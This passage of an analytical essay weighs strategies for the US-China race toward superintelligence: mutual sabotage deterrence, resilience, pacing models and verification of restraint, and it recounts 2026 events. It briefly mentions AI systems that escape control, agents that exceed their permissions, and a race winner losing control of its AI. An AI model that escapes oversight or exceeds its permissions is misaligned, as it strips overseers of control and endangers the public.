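*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, March 2025) was an early critique by three RAND researchers. Mazarr later restated their main objections. He argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also said there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that with both governments watching for that point and ready to strike, a misreading could start a war.

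Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Leader can deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. They also point out that a country can rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere.

The difficulty of detecting a bid for domination and the danger of escalation make each other worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Rival values a balance at 1, domination by Leader at 0 and war at −3. If sabotage doesn't lead to war, it stops a real bid 80% of the time, and sabotaging a harmless project leaves the balance unchanged.

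| Chance that sabotage leads to war | How sure Rival must be that the bid is real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 25% | Sabotage is never worthwhile |

Suppose that one AI programme in 20 is a real bid, and that Rival's intelligence agencies flag 90% of real bids and 5% of harmless programmes. Only 49% of the flagged programmes would be real bids. Even this fairly good intelligence would leave Rival undecided if the chance of war were 10%. At 20%, Rival would not act, and Leader could work that out.

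Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat might not deter, because a government that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The stability rules used earlier would still count sabotage as a deterrent if it left Leader no better off than before the bid, but they assume that the sabotage succeeds. If it works only 80% of the time, and a failed bid leaves Leader no worse off than halting, then bidding gives Leader a 20% chance of dominance without adding to its losses.

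Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a failed bid would harm Leader. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and its defiance would justify harsher measures. They also think threats would be useful even against a government determined to race, if the threats pushed it towards less dangerous methods.

The two sides disagree about almost every arrow on the path:

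| Arrow | Hendrycks and Khoja | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Bid → detected bid | Governments can spy on developers, and automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence | Algorithms are hard to watch, and a breakthrough could take days |
| Detected bid → sabotage | A government would risk war to avoid domination | Leader can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate |
| Sabotage → balance | Data centres and chip supplies are vulnerable | Leader can rebuild, or the attack can start a war |
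| Threat → Leader holds back | Defying the threat is expensive | Holding back costs as much as a successful attack |
| Balance → inspected agreement | Fear of sabotage gives both governments a reason to accept inspections | Fear of sabotage encourages secrecy |

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply to critics is that the dangers they blame on MAIM come from the race to superintelligence itself. This is partly right, because a frightened government might attack even without a published doctrine. But a doctrine can also make attacks more likely by making them seem legitimate, and Hendrycks and Khoja want people to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Judging the plan would require estimates of the chance of war with and without the doctrine, and neither side has made them.

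Sabotage alone is also a poor way out of the race, because Leader can start again once it has rebuilt. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and hope that deterrence will hold for some years while governments set up inspections.

### Surviving the race instead of leaving it

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would let the race continue and make the United States better able to survive it. Mueller, also one of the RAND critics of MAIM, said on a podcast (RAND, 2026) that governments have only limited influence over the pace of AI. He and Frelinger compare the race to steering a boat down unmapped rapids, where much of the task is to survive.

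The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a surprise attack that would destroy its weapons. By the late 1960s, enough weapons would have survived an attack that leaders could wait and think in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller hope that resilient AI systems would have a similar effect. On the graph, Rival would have less reason to take the arrow to war if it could survive falling behind.

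Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, also includes formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres. But Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage works only against vulnerable projects.

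Kato's result about rivals' moves, described earlier, helps to show why hardening data centres matters. If Leader hardens its data centres enough, Rival can no longer reply to a bid for dominance, so Leader has less reason to hold back. Hardening also removes one way a war could start. Which effect matters more depends on whether a bid could succeed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country gets a chance to dominate all at once. If that is right, sabotage has little to prevent. If automated research instead produces a sudden leap, hardened data centres protect the country making the leap.

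Any government can start building resilience without its rival's consent and without knowing exactly how far the rival has got, which is an advantage over both sabotage and treaties. But resilience doesn't end the race. Being able to survive second place also helps little if the winner loses control of its AI, which is why Mazarr adds work on alignment and control to the list.

### Restraint without a treaty

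*Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh shows how rivals could slow down without a treaty or an attack. The model has two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1.

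Let D be the distance by which the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. If D is above 0, both firms face a hazard λ(D) of disaster, which stays the same or rises as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, the hazard continues until safety research catches up, because the existing systems are still dangerous.

Before a disaster, firm i earns profits of e<sup>αA<sub>i</sub> − βA<sub>j</sub></sup>, where j is its rival. Its own progress raises them at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Each firm's profits therefore grow at rate α − β if both race, and at g(α − β), with no hazard, if both keep pace with safety research.

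In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever D is above 0. The firms lose (1 − g)(α − β) in growth by pacing together, so they can sustain it only if λ is at least that large. If a firm's rival always races, the firm loses (1 − g)α by slowing down, because it gives up its own growth and the rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when λ is above (1 − g)α.

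With invented values of 30% a year for α and 20% for β, the three zones described earlier are:

| Speed of safety research, g | Firms can't sustain pacing | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | Pacing is an equilibrium, racing is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 5% a year | 5–15% | Above 15% |
| 0.8 | Below 2% | 2–6% | Above 6% |

At a hazard of 10% a year, faster safety research would move the firms from the middle zone to the last one, because firms that keep pace with it would give up less growth. If the hazard instead rises steadily from zero as D grows, a race is still possible even when safety research is almost as fast as racing, because racing firms would get ahead of the research only slowly.

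Moving from racing to pacing depends on the leader. It waits while the follower races to catch up, and once they are level, both keep pace with safety research. The leader will do this only if safety research is not too far behind, since the wait would otherwise be too long, and if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. The leader may lose little if that expectation is wrong. In one example, near the top of the middle zone, the follower never slows down and the leader goes back to racing, and the leader's payoff is only about 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout.

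Once both firms are pacing, the threat of a renewed race can keep them pacing, but only if each sees the other's progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that keep new capabilities secret for a fixed time before deploying them. Pacing can survive a longer delay when the race is more dangerous. If g is 0.5 and firms discount future profits by 20% a year, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about eight months at a hazard of 6% and about four years at 10%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track the models that companies use internally.

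However, no firm ever wins the race in this model. A firm that gets ahead earns more, but its rival can always keep developing. If an eight-month lead brought dominance, the rival could no longer punish the firm that cheated. The model also treats the speed of safety research as fixed, so racing never takes staff or computing power away from that research.

### Proving restraint

Two governments would find it harder than two firms to see each other's unreleased models. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, splits the problem into two stages. First, each government decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply with the agreed restraint, race openly or cheat in secret.

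A government that doesn't know what its own companies are training can't prove to a rival that they have stopped. The study therefore treats chip registers, licences, audits of data centres and incident reports as part of national security. On the graph, a government can make these moves alone during the race to open a later arrow that both governments must take together. These moves are also easy to reverse. Whether restraint is possible depends on the country that finds transparency more burdensome, so Sytsma and Moon suggest that its rival consider helping it build up supervision.

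Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because a government would also suffer from the disaster it caused. It doesn't deter a government that cheats mainly to reach AGI first. Deterring that government requires detection, which becomes less useful as AGI gets closer. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a secret project in any three months. A project that needs two years has a 6% chance of escaping notice, but one that needs only a year has a 24% chance. Even if inspectors find the one-year project, there may be too little time left to punish anyone.

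Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend arrangements that link a country's treatment after AGI to its behaviour before. For example, a country that cheated might lose its share of the benefits. This penalty would work less well if the cheater won the race, since a dominant country could keep the benefits for itself.

### Is restraint rational for both governments?

In November 2026, the law professors Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

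By the earlier analysis of Leader and Rival, the success of threats or agreements depends on whether each government prefers mutual restraint to racing alone or, if not, expects its rival to notice a defection and respond in time. A case for mutual restraint therefore needs evidence of what each government fears and what it can observe of its rival.

According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), Chinese leaders and company founders worry less than Americans about extinction. They have less computing power and think AI that rapidly improves itself is still far off. Policymakers pay more attention to deepfakes, psychological dependence on chatbots and political unrest, while the companies are trying to catch up with American ones. There are limited signs of concern about larger dangers, including cyberattacks. If China's government sees little danger in racing, it may race even if the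 American government is ready to stop.

Restraint also has to look fair to the country that is behind. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that the language of arms control could be used to lock in existing technological gaps. It isn't a government statement, but the worry is reasonable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits until the follower has caught up. A treaty that froze both countries where they are now would therefore require a larger concession from China than the follower makes in the model. Letting China catch up first would require more than the United States government seems willing to give.

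Mutual restraint could still be rational. The same commentary accepts that the countries share some dangers and suggests starting with incident reports and tests of AI agents that exceed their permissions. But these are much smaller steps than slowing frontier development.

### What happened in 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a slowdown. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of other American developers, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. Critics such as the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

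The governments had meanwhile begun to control who could use the best models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, reported in July that American officials were using export controls as an unofficial licensing system for new models. China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting access to approved users. Each government feared that the other would use its models for cyberattacks. These controls amount to nonproliferation without an agreement, and they don't limit how fast developers train the next model. But what officials learn from licensing models could later help them verify a slowdown.

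The September summit between Trump and Xi produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to make accidental escalation less likely. The dialogue and the channel include no verification or enforcement and do not limit development. On the graph, an incident channel makes Leader less likely to blame Rival for an attack by criminals or by an escaped AI system, but it does not end the race.

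The US government also moved in the opposite direction. In mid-October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, and in November the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The presidents' November agreement on human involvement in military operations did not limit AI development.

The formal models treat a developer as a single actor, but its employees can sign statements, refuse work or reveal what their company is doing. Leaks could matter a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because they shorten the time a firm can race in secret. But they would not help both governments equally. AI Frontiers notes that China's leading AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it when asked, so China's rivals probably can't rely on Chinese employees to expose a secret project.

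Voters are also missing from these models. Wildeford and Delaney expect that if an American government made a deal under threat of sabotage, it could look as if it had given in to blackmail, even if the deal was good. Fear of war might instead push the government into a bad deal.

By early December, neither government had moved from racing to restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training, but they can end such delays at any time. The employees had asked for tools to make a slowdown possible, and the governments had opened a channel to discuss accidents. These steps could make it easier to leave the race later, but none of them requires a government to stop racing.
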